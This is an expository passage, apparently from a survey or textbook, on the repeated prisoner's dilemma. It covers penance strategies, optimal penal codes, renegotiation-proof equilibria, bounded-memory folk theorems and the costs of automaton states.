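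The two required values of δ coincide only if T − R = P − S, meaning that defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. If the temptation were 90 instead of 120, both gains would be 15 points, and tit-for-tat would be subgame perfect only at δ = 0.25. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derived the general conditions in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* and called such an equilibrium "accidental".

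They also showed that the problem affects every strategy that responds only to the opponent's moves. Suppose player 2 uses such a strategy, and compare two histories that differ only in player 2's own past moves. Player 2 will behave the same way after both, so player 1's best reply must earn the same payoff in both cases.

If this is true over a range of discount factors, the two streams of payoffs must match round by round. Each of the four outcomes gives player 1 a different payoff, so play must also be identical after the two histories. Player 2's moves then never affect later play, so player 2 has no reason to cooperate. Permanent defection is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind that survives small changes in δ.

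Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift avoid the problem because they also respond to the player's own moves. Under either strategy, a player who has just defected expects punishment, acts accordingly, and does not treat the other player's retaliation as a new offence.

### Making the defector pay

Penance is closer to tit-for-tat. After a defection, the defector cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. A defector who refuses to cooperate in the penance round has to do penance in the next round instead.

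The defector gains 45 points by defecting, then gets 15 instead of 75 in the next round, so penance deters defection when δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 0.75. Tit-for-tat becomes a Nash equilibrium at the same threshold because its first round of retaliation is the same. After that round, the former defector retaliates in turn under tit-for-tat, while under penance both players return to cooperation.

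The defector must also be willing to accept the penance. Cooperating against a defector gives 15 points instead of the 30 from defecting, but refusing delays the return to cooperation by a round. Accepting loses 15 points now and gains 60 in the next round, which is worthwhile when δ is at least 15/60 = 0.25. The victim is willing to punish because defecting against a cooperator gives 120 points, the highest payoff in the game.

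If δ is between 0.5 and 0.75, one round of penance is too lenient but two rounds are enough. The defector then loses 60 points in each of the next two rounds, and 60(δ + δ²) is at least 45 when δ is at least 0.5. At the start of a two-round penance, the defector's average payoff is

15(1 − δ²) + 75δ² = 15 + 60δ².

A defector could get 30 by refusing every time, so the average must be at least 30, which again requires a δ of at least 0.5. Two-round penance therefore works for the same values of δ as grim trigger.

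A longer penance can overcompensate the victim. The victim loses 60 points from the original defection and gains 45 in each round of penance. At a δ of 0.8, one round leaves the victim 24 points worse off than if nobody had defected, but two rounds leave the victim about 5 points better off. This is harmless if both players see every move, but if they could disagree about who defected first, each would have a reason to claim to be the victim. The players should therefore use one round when δ is at least 0.75 and two only when they have to.

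Penance also requires a convention for rounds in which both players defect, since each is then both offender and victim. They could agree to ignore the double defection or choose in advance which player will do penance.

### Optimal penal codes

The punishments so far have come from a list of familiar rules. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proposed a way to search directly for the most effective one. A plan consists of an initial path of play and a punishment path for each player. If a player departs from any path, including a punishment path, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment. Abreu called such a plan a simple strategy profile.

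An optimal penal code punishes each player with the subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player the lowest payoff. As Fudenberg and Maskin explain, such punishments can sustain any outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain, regardless of when or how the player deviated. If any credible threat deters a deviation, the worst one does too. Because the punishment doesn't depend on the deviation, the designer can check two or three paths instead of a separate response to every possible history.

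In the prisoner's dilemma, optimal penal codes cannot punish a defector more harshly than grim trigger, which already holds the defector to the minmax payoff of 30. Two-round penance gives the defector the same average payoff when δ is 0.5, but it is milder than grim trigger when δ is higher.

The method matters in games where the one-shot equilibrium payoff is well above the minmax payoff. In the duopoly described earlier, two firms with no costs sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each produces 3, they share the monopoly profit and earn 18 each. A firm that cheats does best by producing 4.5, which earns 20.25. If the firms respond by returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, each earns 16 from then on. The cheating firm gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later round, so this threat deters cheating only if δ is at least about 0.53.

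*Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) found that the best symmetric punishment has a "stick-and-carrot" form. The firms flood the market for one round and then go back to collusion. In the example, each firm produces 12 units, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. A firm that cheats gains 2.25 but loses 18 in the next round, so cheating is unprofitable when δ is at least 2.25/18 = 0.125. A firm cannot gain by producing less during the price war, because its rival's 12 units keep the price at zero and producing less would bring another round of the war.

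MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels, shows that firms with a small unit cost can punish even more severely, because they can lose money by producing goods that sell for nothing. The threshold then falls to 1/9. With a unit cost of 0.1 and a δ of 1/9, each firm would produce about 22 units in the punishment round and lose about 2.2. At this δ, the punishment leaves a cheating firm with an average profit of zero. The firm could get the same by shutting down, so a harsher punishment would not be credible. A price war of several rounds cannot lower the threshold further.

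These differences in thresholds can exaggerate the benefit of a harsh punishment. Two firms with a δ of 0.3 can't sustain full collusion by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium, but the same threat can sustain slightly less collusion. If each produces about 3.45, neither gains by cheating, and each earns 17.6 instead of the 18 it would earn under full collusion. Players in the running dilemma can't cooperate partially within a round, because each must either cooperate or defect.

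More firms make collusion harder under either threat, because each firm's share of the monopoly profit becomes smaller relative to what it could earn by expanding its output while the others restrict theirs. With ten firms and a small unit cost, the threshold discount factor is about 0.75 for a return to the one-shot equilibrium and 0.67 for the stick and carrot.

Abreu's simple solution applies to punishments that treat all firms alike. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes passages in which Abreu writes that the best asymmetric punishments have a complicated structure and are harder to describe fully. Asymmetric punishments still deserve attention because they can hurt an offender without hurting the victim.

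### Why the players might call off a punishment

Subgame perfection requires only that neither player can gain by acting alone. After a defection under grim trigger, both players would rather return to 75 a round than get 30 forever. If they can talk, the victim might offer to overlook the defection just this once, and the defector would gladly accept. If both players expect this, the threat of permanent defection deters nobody.

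Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that the usual reasoning is inconsistent. Theorists tend to assume that players will agree on a good equilibrium at the start, perhaps because they can negotiate. But players who can negotiate at the start should also be able to negotiate after a defection, when the rest of the game looks the same as it did at the beginning.

They give two definitions of an equilibrium that can withstand such talks. Both refer to its continuation equilibria, which are the strategies that remain to be played after each possible history.

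- A subgame-perfect equilibrium is **weakly renegotiation-proof** if no continuation equilibrium is better for both players than another continuation equilibrium of the same plan.
- A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is **strongly renegotiation-proof** if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is better for both players than any of its continuation equilibria.

Grim trigger fails the weak test because both players prefer its cooperative phase, where each gets 75, to its punishment phase, where each gets 30. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds doesn't fix this. With two rounds of mutual defection and a δ of 0.8, each player averages 58.8 from the start of the punishment, and both would still prefer to skip it.

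Permanent defection from the first round passes the weak test because every continuation is the same, so the players have no better one within the plan to switch to. It fails the strong test if the dilemma also has a cooperative plan that is weakly renegotiation-proof.

### Van Damme's answer

Farrell first raised the problem in unpublished notes in 1983 and conjectured that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only permanent defection would survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986) disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, and a reviewer of the published version (1989) called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Van Damme proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above minmax with punishments that the punishing player profits from carrying out.

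The victim will not agree to cancel a penance. In the two-round version at a δ of 0.5, the defector averages 30 and the victim averages 108.75 from the start of the penance. Returning to 75 each straight away would help the defector but hurt the victim. No other proposal could benefit both, because every round of the plan is either CC or the outcome in which the defector cooperates alone. Averages of those two outcomes are all efficient, so any change that helps one player hurts the other. Cooperation backed by penance is therefore strongly renegotiation-proof.

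Farrell and Maskin add in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply to van Damme, that the requirement calls for no extra patience, because mutual cooperation is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect. In the running game, these are the discount factors from 0.5 up, as the calculation for two-round penance confirms.

They also found a condition that applies to other two-player games. Suppose the players want to sustain certain average payoffs. For each player, they need a pair of actions that punishes that player for deviating. The offender's best reply must earn less than the offender's target payoff, and the victim must earn at least the victim's target. If such pairs exist, the target payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof when δ is close enough to 1. The condition is also necessary, apart from borderline cases. Günther (2017),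 in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in one step of the proof, but the result holds with a corrected argument.

In the running game, one punishment pair of actions per player is enough for every target. Player 1's punishment is for player 1 to cooperate while player 2 defects. Player 1 can get at most 30 by deviating from it, and player 2 gets 120 while it is carried out. The dilemma is unusually convenient because the victim can hold the offender to minmax while earning more than in any equilibrium.

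### Games in which renegotiation does more damage

In the quantity-setting duopoly, the stick-and-carrot punishment fails the test because both firms would rather collude than flood the market. The firms could use a version of penance instead, in which a firm that cheats shuts down for a round while its rival produces 8 units and earns 32. The cheater could earn at most 4 by producing during its punishment, and the rival could gain at most 4 by producing 6 units instead of 8. Either firm would lose 18 in the next round if it deviated, so both comply when δ is at least 4/18, or about 0.22. That is more than the 0.125 required for the stick and carrot, but much less than the 0.53 required for a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium.

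An equal split is the easiest to enforce. Farrell and Maskin calculate that when patient firms share the whole monopoly profit, renegotiation rules out any split that gives one firm less than a ninth of it. The firm with the small share has little to lose, and the firm with the large share would have to give up profit to punish it. If the punishments must also be efficient, the minimum share rises to a quarter.

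Price competition is more restrictive. If a punishing firm sets a profitable price, the offender can undercut it slightly and take almost all of that profit. To prevent this, the punishing firm has to choose its price at random, which reduces its earnings. Each firm must then get at least about 32% of the monopoly profit for the arrangement to be weakly renegotiation-proof, and no arrangement is strongly renegotiation-proof when δ is close to 1.

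Renegotiation can even rule out cooperation completely. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone-paper-scissors in which a player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing or tying. In the one-shot equilibrium, the players choose at random and average 1/3 each. They could average 1/2 by taking turns to win, but no punishment can enforce this. However one player punishes the other, the offender's best reply gets the offender at least as much as the punisher. But such games are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof when the players are patient enough.

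### Doubts about the concept

Farrell and Maskin are not fully satisfied with either of their definitions. The weak definition allows permanent defection even when a better plan is available. The strong definition can rule out an equilibrium because both players prefer some alternative, even though that alternative may not be credible itself. In some games, such as the price-setting example, no equilibrium satisfies the strong definition.

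Others have proposed different tests. Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the weak definition and strengthened it in another way, so that a solution always exists. Pearce allowed a plan to include punishments that hurt both players, provided that no alternative plan would do better even in its own worst punishment. Under that test, patient players lose almost nothing to renegotiation. The disagreement is about what the players would compare when they renegotiate. In Pearce's version, they recognize that some unpleasant threat is necessary and ask only whether a milder one would work.

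The basic objection to grim trigger, that a victim would rather forgive a defection than punish it forever, has a weakness. A victim who forgives expects cooperation to resume, but the threat of permanent defection was the players' only reason to cooperate, and they have just shown that they will not carry it out. The defector could cheat again and ask for forgiveness again. A victim who understands this may refuse to forgive, even though both players would gain if cooperation did resume.

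In related work on social norms, Asheim argued that the prospect of being cheated again can deter players from renegotiating a punishment. Suppose any player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. If the victim proposes to cancel a punishment, the defector can pretend to agree, cheat once more, and then insist on returning to that agreement. Under some rules, the defector would go unpunished for cheating again, since neither player was doing what the agreement required.

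Whether a punishment will be carried out can also depend on when the players can renegotiate. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) considers relationships in which each period has a stage for payments and a stage for actions. It notes that earlier studies allowed renegotiation at different points in the period, often implicitly. The timing matters because one party may be willing to pay a debt to restart cooperation, but the players' incentives may change once the payment has been made.

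With three or more players, some of them might make a deal that excludes the rest. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are the right ones for larger groups, because the definitions cover only changes that everyone accepts. Their results do extend mathematically to such groups.

These doubts do not weaken the case for penance in the two-player dilemma, because it passes the strictest of these tests and requires no more patience than grim trigger. Its main practical drawback is that the offender has to cooperate while the other player openly exploits this cooperation, whereas under mutual defection the offender only has to keep defecting.

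### The punishments compared

The table gives the lowest δ at which each rule sustains permanent cooperation in the running game. The third column shows what the victim gains or loses, when δ is 0.8, by carrying out the punishment instead of returning to cooperation at once. These are present values at the start of the punishment.

| Response to a defection | Lowest δ | Effect on the victim at δ = 0.8 | Would the players call it off? |
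|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection forever (grim trigger) | 0.5 | −225 | Yes, both gain by doing so |
| Mutual defection for three rounds | 0.544 | −110 | Yes, both gain by doing so |
| Mutual defection for two rounds | 0.618 | −81 | Yes, both gain by doing so |
| Mutual defection for one round (win-stay lose-shift) | None below 1 | −45 | Yes, both gain by doing so |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 as a Nash equilibrium, never subgame perfect | −8 | The victim prefers to forgive even without an agreement |
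| Penance for one round | 0.75 | +45 | No, the victim would refuse |
| Penance for two rounds | 0.5 | +81 | No, the victim would refuse |

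## Writing the strategy with a limited memory of the past

All these punishments require both players to be able to look back any number of rounds. Under grim trigger, a defection in round 1 still determines their moves in round 1,000. Real records are often shorter. *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) mentions institutions that remove all records after a certain number of years and groups that pass on what happened by word of mouth. Suppose instead that a player's move can depend only on the outcomes of the last M rounds, called the window.

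An equilibrium between strategies limited in this way is still an equilibrium when either player may switch to a strategy that uses the full history. If player 2 reacts only to the window, player 1 faces the same prospects after any two histories that end in the same window. Player 1 therefore has a best reply that also depends only on the window, even with a complete record of the past. In some games, a player can remember fewer rounds than the opponent and do just as well. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025) summarises conditions under which this happens.

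### Cooperation with one round of memory

Permanent cooperation needs very little memory. Barlo and Carmona (2004), in *Time Dependent Bounded Recall Strategies Are Enough to Play the Discounted Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, describe a version of grim trigger with a memory of one round (M = 1), in which a player cooperates in the first round and after that only if both players cooperated in the previous round (CC).

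After CC, the choice is the same as under grim trigger, so cooperating is best when δ is at least 0.5. After any other outcome, the opponent will defect. A player who cooperates then gets 15 instead of 30, and the outcome is CD or DC, so the opponent defects again in the next round. Defecting is therefore best at any δ, and following the strategy is best in both cases when δ is at least 0.5. The one-round rule differs from grim trigger only if both players happen to cooperate in the same round after a defection, because it then returns to cooperation while grim trigger keeps defecting.

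Players who remember the last k rounds can limit punishment to k rounds. They cooperate in the first round. In each later round, they cooperate if the last outcome was CC or the last k outcomes were all DD, and defect otherwise. The table shows a check of this rule for k = 2.

| Latest outcomes | Move | Effect of departing once | Following is best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | Gain 45 now, lose 45 in each of the next two rounds | δ ≥ 0.618 |
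| DD, DD | C | The same | δ ≥ 0.618 |
| CD or DC | D | Lose 15 now, and cooperation resumes one round later | Always |
| A single DD after any other outcome | D | Lose 15 now, and cooperation resumes two rounds later | Always |

With k = 1, the rule is win-stay, lose-shift, which cannot sustain cooperation in the running game. Players who remember one round can punish with mutual defection for one round or forever, but not for two rounds, because they cannot tell the first round of mutual defection from the second.

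Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, describe a similar rule for any two-player game in which the players want to repeat a single pair of actions that gives both more than minmax. Taken literally, their rule requires that pair in every round of the window. This would restart the punishment after one round of renewed cooperation, because the window would then contain both DD and CC. Requiring the pair only in the latest round is safer.

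The rule works because players can detect a lone deviation immediately. One player cannot change CC to DD or DD to CC, so a lone deviation always produces CD or DC, which occur in neither the plan nor the punishment.

### When a defection drops out of the window

Many of the payoffs that the folk theorems allow require plans in which CD and DC are legitimate outcomes, and a player may then be able to disguise a deviation. In an example from Barlo and Carmona, the plan is CD, DD, DD, CD, CD and then CC forever. Any departure is supposed to lead to permanent defection, but the players remember only four rounds. Player 1 defects in round 1, so the outcome is DD instead of CD. Both players defect in rounds 2 and 3. In rounds 4 and 5, player 1 cooperates while player 2 is still defecting as a punishment. The four outcomes the players remember are now DD, DD, CD, CD, as the plan requires, so both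 cooperate from round 6 on. In the running game, player 1 would have gained 15 points in round 1 without losing any later.

A window of six rounds prevents this trick, because player 1 would also need a CC in round 6 to match the plan and cannot produce one while player 2 defects. Barlo and Carmona concluded that a long enough window always solves the problem in the prisoner's dilemma if the players also know which round they are in.

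The strategy in that proof fails in an example that Barlo and colleagues credit to an anonymous referee. The players alternate between CD and DC, and both defect forever if either departs from the pattern. With unlimited memory, this plan is an equilibrium of the running game when δ is at least 1/6.

Suppose the players remember four rounds and the window is DD, DC, CD, DC. The oldest outcome breaks the pattern, so both players should defect. But if player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, the outcome is CD, which continues the pattern. The DD then drops out, the window becomes DC, CD, DC, CD, and player 2 sees no break in the pattern. Player 1 loses 15 points in that round but restores a plan worth about 61.7 points a round, at a δ of 0.8, instead of 30. Player 1 will therefore not carry out the punishment, so the strategies are not subgame perfect.

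Remembering more rounds does not help, because the same thing can happen whenever only the oldest outcome in the window is wrong. Forgiving such histories does not help either, because a player could then profit in the same way when the two oldest outcomes are wrong. If the window ends in DD, DC, CD, for example, player 2 can cooperate while player 1 defects. This adds a DC and leaves only one wrong outcome, in the oldest position, which the players would now forgive. If they also forgive two wrong outcomes, the same problem arises with three, and so on. Eventually they would have to forgive a defection in the latest round, and then neither player would have a reason to cooperate while the other defects.

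### Why penance is hard to remember

One-round penance has a related problem. When player 1 defects, the offence gives the outcome DC and the penance then gives CD. When player 2 defects, the order is reversed. A single CD can therefore be either player 2's offence or player 1's penance, and the players can tell which only from earlier outcomes.

Suppose the players remember four rounds and blame whoever defected first in that window. Player 2 defects and then does penance, twice. The window is CD, DC, CD, DC, and both players should now return to cooperation. Instead, player 2 defects a third time. The first CD drops out, leaving DC, CD, DC, CD, the same record that two offences and two penances by player 1 would leave. Under their rule, the players read the latest CD as player 1's penance and cooperate. Player 2 has gained 45 points and escapes punishment.

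The players could instead treat the latest lone defection in a window filled with alternating defections as an offence. Each punishment would then count as a new offence, and the alternation would never end. The same pattern makes tit-for-tat fail, because patient players would rather forgive than continue it. A longer window would not solve the problem, because a longer run of alternation could still fill it.

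A finite automaton avoids this difficulty because its state records who owes penance, no matter how long ago the dispute began. It can run penance with three states: nobody owes penance, player 1 owes it, or player 2 owes it.

Barlo and colleagues reduce the difficulties to two requirements. The players must be able to tell from the window alone that someone has deviated and who it was. Alternation backed by mutual defection fails the first requirement, and penance can fail the second. Players who punish with mutual defection do not need to know who deviated, because the punishment is the same whoever it was. Players with limited memory therefore have a reason to choose mutual defection over penance, even though it is more open to renegotiation.

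### Building a signal into the plan

For two players, Barlo and colleagues solve the detection problem by changing the plan instead of the punishment. The players regularly go through a short sequence of outcomes that neither player can fake alone. After seeing it, they know where they are in the plan and can ignore everything before it. Patient players care little about the order of outcomes within a cycle, so putting this sequence at the start has little effect on their average payoffs.

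In the prisoner's dilemma, each cycle begins with CC at least twice, continues with DD at least once, and then runs through DC and CD in the proportions that the target payoffs require. Suppose the signal is two rounds of CC. The players then follow these rules:

- At the start of the game, they begin the cycle.
- If the window contains CC twice in a row and every later outcome has followed the cycle, they play its next step.
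- If the window is all DD, or all DD except for a CC in the latest round, they play CC. This restarts the cycle after a punishment.
- In every other case, they defect.

After a deviation, both players defect until the window contains only DD, so the punishment lasts about M rounds. A player who cooperates during the punishment puts a CD or DC into the window, and the count starts again.

The players could approximate the alternating plan with a cycle of CC twice, DD once, DC ten times and CD ten times. Each player collects 150 + 30 + 1,200 + 150 = 1,530 points in 23 rounds, an average of about 66.5, compared with 67.5 for pure alternation. With a hundred rounds each of DC and CD, the average rises to about 67.4. A window of 24 rounds suffices for the shorter cycle if the players are patient enough. The window has to be one round longer than the cycle so that it always contains a complete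 signal. The formula in the general proof is much more conservative and would give a window of about 300 rounds.

CC is a suitable signal because it differs from DD in both players' moves, so one player alone cannot produce it during a punishment, when both should be defecting. The minimum numbers of CC and DD rounds prevent two other deceptions.

If the signal were a single CC, a player could restart the cycle at a convenient moment. Player 1 is supposed to defect in the last of the ten DC rounds. If player 1 cooperates instead, the outcome is CC, and both players take it for the start of a new cycle. Player 1 gives up 45 points in that round but avoids the ten rounds of CD that should have come next. With a signal of two CC rounds, the same move produces only one CC after a run of DC, so the players start the punishment.

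Without the DD, a player could prolong the signal. After CC, CC, the next outcome would be DC. If player 1 cooperated instead, the last two outcomes would still be CC, CC, and the players would again expect DC next. Player 1 could do this in every round and get 75 each time, while the cycle without DD averages about 68, so a very patient player 1 would keep cooperating forever. When DD follows the signal, both players have to defect. If one of them cooperates instead, the outcome is CD or DC, which reveals the deviation.

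The signal also requires the players to be more patient. Pure alternation needs a δ of only 1/6, because it has no rounds of mutual cooperation in which a player would be tempted to defect. The new cycle has two rounds of CC, and after the second, player 2 faces one round of DD and ten rounds of being exploited. The cycle therefore needs a δ of about 0.88. Switching between DC and CD within the last twenty rounds lowers this to about 0.70 without changing the average or the signal.

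### The bounded-memory folk theorem

The theorem in the 2011 paper covers two-player games in which some feasible payoffs give both players more than minmax, and games with more players that satisfy full dimensionality. For any margin of error ε, there is a memory length M and a discount factor δ* such that, whenever δ is at least δ*, players with M rounds of memory can come within ε of any feasible payoffs at or above minmax in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

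The memory length M depends on the game and the accuracy required, but not on the target or on how far δ exceeds δ*. A designer who accepts an error of one point can therefore use the same memory length for every target, and more patient players do not need a longer one.

Some error is unavoidable because, in the dilemma, a window of M rounds can take only 4ᴹ forms. Play must therefore eventually enter a cycle of limited length, and such cycles can produce only certain averages. The players do not randomise, draw lots in public or send messages, and they do not need to know which round they are in.

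In the 2011 paper, minmax means the lowest payoff opponents can hold a player to without choosing their actions at random. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), extends the result to players who can randomise in each round. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the minmax payoff is 30 with or without randomising. In a game like matching heads and tails, where punishing works best with a coin toss, the 2016 result covers lower payoffs than the 2011 result.

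Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues restate the version without randomisation in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a study of learning programs in repeated games. They extend the punishment by one round so that nearly every deviation leaves the deviator strictly worse off, which adds at most n + 5 rounds to the window in a game with n players. Their statement omits full dimensionality, but games with three or more players still need some such condition. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players with identical payoffs cannot sustain every payoff above minmax even with unlimited memory, and limiting their memories cannot add equilibria.

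### Three or more players

In larger groups, the players usually need a different punishment for each offender, so they also have to identify who deviated. Barlo and colleagues show how a short record can make this impossible. Three players each choose α, β or γ. To punish one of them, the other two choose α, and the offender's best reply is β. If all three choose α, any one of them could be the player who was being punished and deviated by choosing α instead of β.

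If the window is full of such rounds, it does not identify a particular offender. The strategies must still specify what happens next, and they can target at most one player. Any other player who is facing punishment can exploit this by choosing α in every round, at a small loss each time, until the window contains nothing else. The others then move on to a continuation that this player prefers. A longer window delays the escape but does not prevent it.

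The players again use signals, but they now need one for every kind of continuation. They choose two combinations of actions, s and s′, that differ in every player's move. Each signal consists of s′ twice, s several times and s′ once, and the number of repetitions of s identifies what comes next. In a three-player game, two, three or four repetitions signal the punishment of player 1, 2 or 3. Five signal the normal plan. Six, seven or eight signal the phase after the punishment of player 1, 2 or 3, when the other players receive a reward for having punished that player.

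These signals create a new incentive problem, because offenders have to help announce their own punishment. If every wrong move restarted the announcement, an offender who benefited from a wrong move could repeat it forever and never reach the punishment. Barlo and colleagues therefore have the other players continue the signal whatever the offender does, and add a fixed number of rounds, T, to the punishment for each wrong move. Once the minmax phase begins, the other players ignore the offender's moves, since an offender at minmax cannot gain from changing them.

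The strategy requires a long memory, at least 8T + K + 18 rounds in the proof for three players, where K is the number of rounds in the ordinary cycle. Barlo and colleagues compare the signals to "a set of rituals that have to be played every so often". The comparison fits the mathematics, but the theorem does not imply that real groups hold rituals for this reason.

### Using a calendar or a wider choice of actions

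The signals can be simpler if the players know the number of the round. Mailath and Olszewski, who worked on the problem at the same time, reserve certain rounds for announcements. In a simple version for the running game, the players alternate between DC and CD for 20 rounds and play CC in round 21, but only if everyone has followed the plan so far. After a deviation, both defect for the rest of the block, including round 21. Because they did not play CC in that round, they defect throughout the next block as well. Neither player can restore cooperation alone, because CC requires both to cooperate.

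This plan needs 21 rounds of memory and gives each player an average of about 67.9 points, slightly more than pure alternation. The players do not need a second CC or a DD, because they can use the calendar to identify which CC counts as an announcement.

For three or more players, Mailath and Olszewski use an announcement phase of 2n + 1 rounds, one for each possible continuation. In each round, certain actions mean yes and others mean no. The players cannot require unanimity, because a player who is about to be punished chooses the action with the highest immediate payoff, so in some cases they accept n − 1 matching votes. The published version, *Folk theorems with bounded recall under (almost) perfect monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2011), keeps the result for strategies with bounded recall. Mailath and Morris (2006) found that such strategies also make it possible for players who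 receive noisy signals to coordinate even when their records differ slightly.

Barlo and colleagues object that a calendar reintroduces unlimited memory, because the round number grows without bound. The objection is strong if the purpose is to limit everything a player must keep track of. It is weaker against the 21-round plan, where players only need to know their position in the current block. Firms that review an agreement every January already have a repeating calendar of this kind.

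When players have a wide choice of actions, they can sometimes cooperate while remembering only the last round. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves a folk theorem for patient players with rich action sets, such as firms that can choose any quantity to produce. The players record the past in small variations of their current actions. A firm that should produce about 3 units could produce 3.001 in one phase of the agreement and 3.002 in another, so the last round alone would show which phase they were in. With two players, the theorem also requires a common punishment, which is one that works for both players. The article also gives examples of games in which some equilibrium payoffs cannot be reached with one round of memory.

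Players who can only cooperate or defect have no small variations to use. With one round of memory, they cannot follow the cycle of one CC and two CDs that averages 35 and 105, because after a CD they would not know whether to play CD again or return to CC. Barlo and colleagues found that in some games with few actions, one round of memory cannot sustain any efficient outcome, however patient the players are. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, permanent cooperation is efficient and needs only one round of memory.

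### Does forgetting narrow the predictions?

In a 1981 survey of repeated games, Aumann suggested that limits on memory might reduce the enormous number of equilibria. The idea seemed reasonable because the folk theorems rely on players' ability to react to the past in any way. If players had to use simpler strategies, perhaps fewer outcomes would remain and the theory's predictions would be sharper.

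Aumann's suggestion is partly right when players remember only one round and have few actions, as the cycle that averages 35 and 105 illustrates. But the effect fades quickly with longer memory. *Repeated Games with M-Period Bounded Memory (Pure Strategies)* (Sabourian, 1998) shows that the set of equilibrium outcomes expands very fast as memory grows, for players who do not discount, do not randomise and choose from finitely many actions. The 2011 theorem showed that, for patient players, a long enough finite memory restores almost the whole set.

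Results that narrow the set of equilibria depend on further assumptions. Barlo and colleagues discuss work by Liu and Skrzypacz in which one long-lived player meets a series of short-lived ones. Only the equilibria of the one-shot game remain when memory is limited in this model, but its players can react only to each other's past actions, not their own. Kalai and colleagues found that this restriction also causes problems for strategies like tit-for-tat when memory is unlimited.

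Aumann and Sorin showed in 1989 that bounded recall leads to cooperation under certain conditions. The game must have common interests, meaning that one outcome is best for both players. Each player must also allow for a small chance that the other is following a fixed strategy with bounded recall, and the possible strategies must include every one that repeats the same action regardless of the past. The equilibria must not involve randomisation. They call each condition essential. The prisoner's dilemma does not have common interests, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

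Unequal memories can enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs. If two players remember more than a third player does, they may be able to coordinate their moves in a pattern that the third cannot recognise, and so hold that player below the usual minmax payoff. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* finds that the extent of this hidden coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' memory to the victim's. Such coordination cannot arise in a two-player dilemma, which has only one punisher, and a player who always defects is sure of at least 30 without remembering anything.

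## When every extra state of a strategy costs something

Under a memory limit, players can use any amount of memory up to the limit without reducing their payoffs. The results change if each state of the automaton that runs a player's strategy reduces that player's payoff. For example, a firm might pay to keep staff ready for a price war. If the threat of a price war prevents one, the firm has a reason to stop paying for the staff.

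### Dropping an unused punishment

Grim trigger is a machine with two states.

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating (start) | C | Cooperating | Punishing |
| Punishing | D | Punishing | Punishing |

Two players who both use grim trigger stay in its cooperating state forever. Suppose each player loses λ points a round for every state in their machine, whether or not they use it, so each averages 75 − 2λ. A player who drops the punishing state and always cooperates still gets 75 from the game but loses only λ. Grim trigger is therefore not an equilibrium at any positive λ, and tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Once one player always cooperates, the other could defect in every round and earn 120 from the game.

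Rubinstein's model gives the number of states the least possible weight. Players care first about their long-run average payoff and prefer fewer states only to break ties. They still drop the punishing state, because doing so leaves their payoff unchanged.

Under these preferences, both machines in an equilibrium must have the same number of states. If one player's machine has m states, the other player faces at most m different situations and needs only one decision for each, so neither player will use more states than the other.

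The players also avoid using extra states just to count rounds. Suppose player 1 is to cooperate for two rounds, while player 2 cooperates in the first and defects in the second. If player 1 has two cooperating states to keep track of the round, one is unnecessary, because player 1 can use the change in player 2's move as the signal to move on. In an equilibrium, therefore, whenever one player's move changes within the repeating cycle, the other's must change too. The cycle can contain CC and DD, or CD and DC, but no other combination.

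Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, showed that when players avoid unnecessary states, every Nash equilibrium payoff must lie on one of the payoff table's two diagonals, the one joining CC and DD or the one joining CD and DC. In the running game, the players can still get equal payoffs between 30 and 75 each, or take turns exploiting each other and share an average total of 135. The cycle of one CC and two CDs that gives them 35 and 105 is no longer an equilibrium. Player 1 cooperates in every round of that cycle, so player 1 needs only one state to play it and would discard the states that deter player 2 from always defecting.

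### Punishing first

Mutual cooperation survives in Nash equilibrium because the players can put the punishment at the beginning. They defect for a while and then cooperate forever, so each needs the defecting states to get through the opening. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, suggest viewing the opening as "a signal of strength".

Neither player needs the defecting states once the opening is over. Rubinstein therefore proposed a stricter test, semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player would want to change machines at any point during play. Mutual cooperation fails this test because, once the players have reached permanent CC, each can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, get the same 75 and save the cost of the other states. If both switch, either can gain by defecting.

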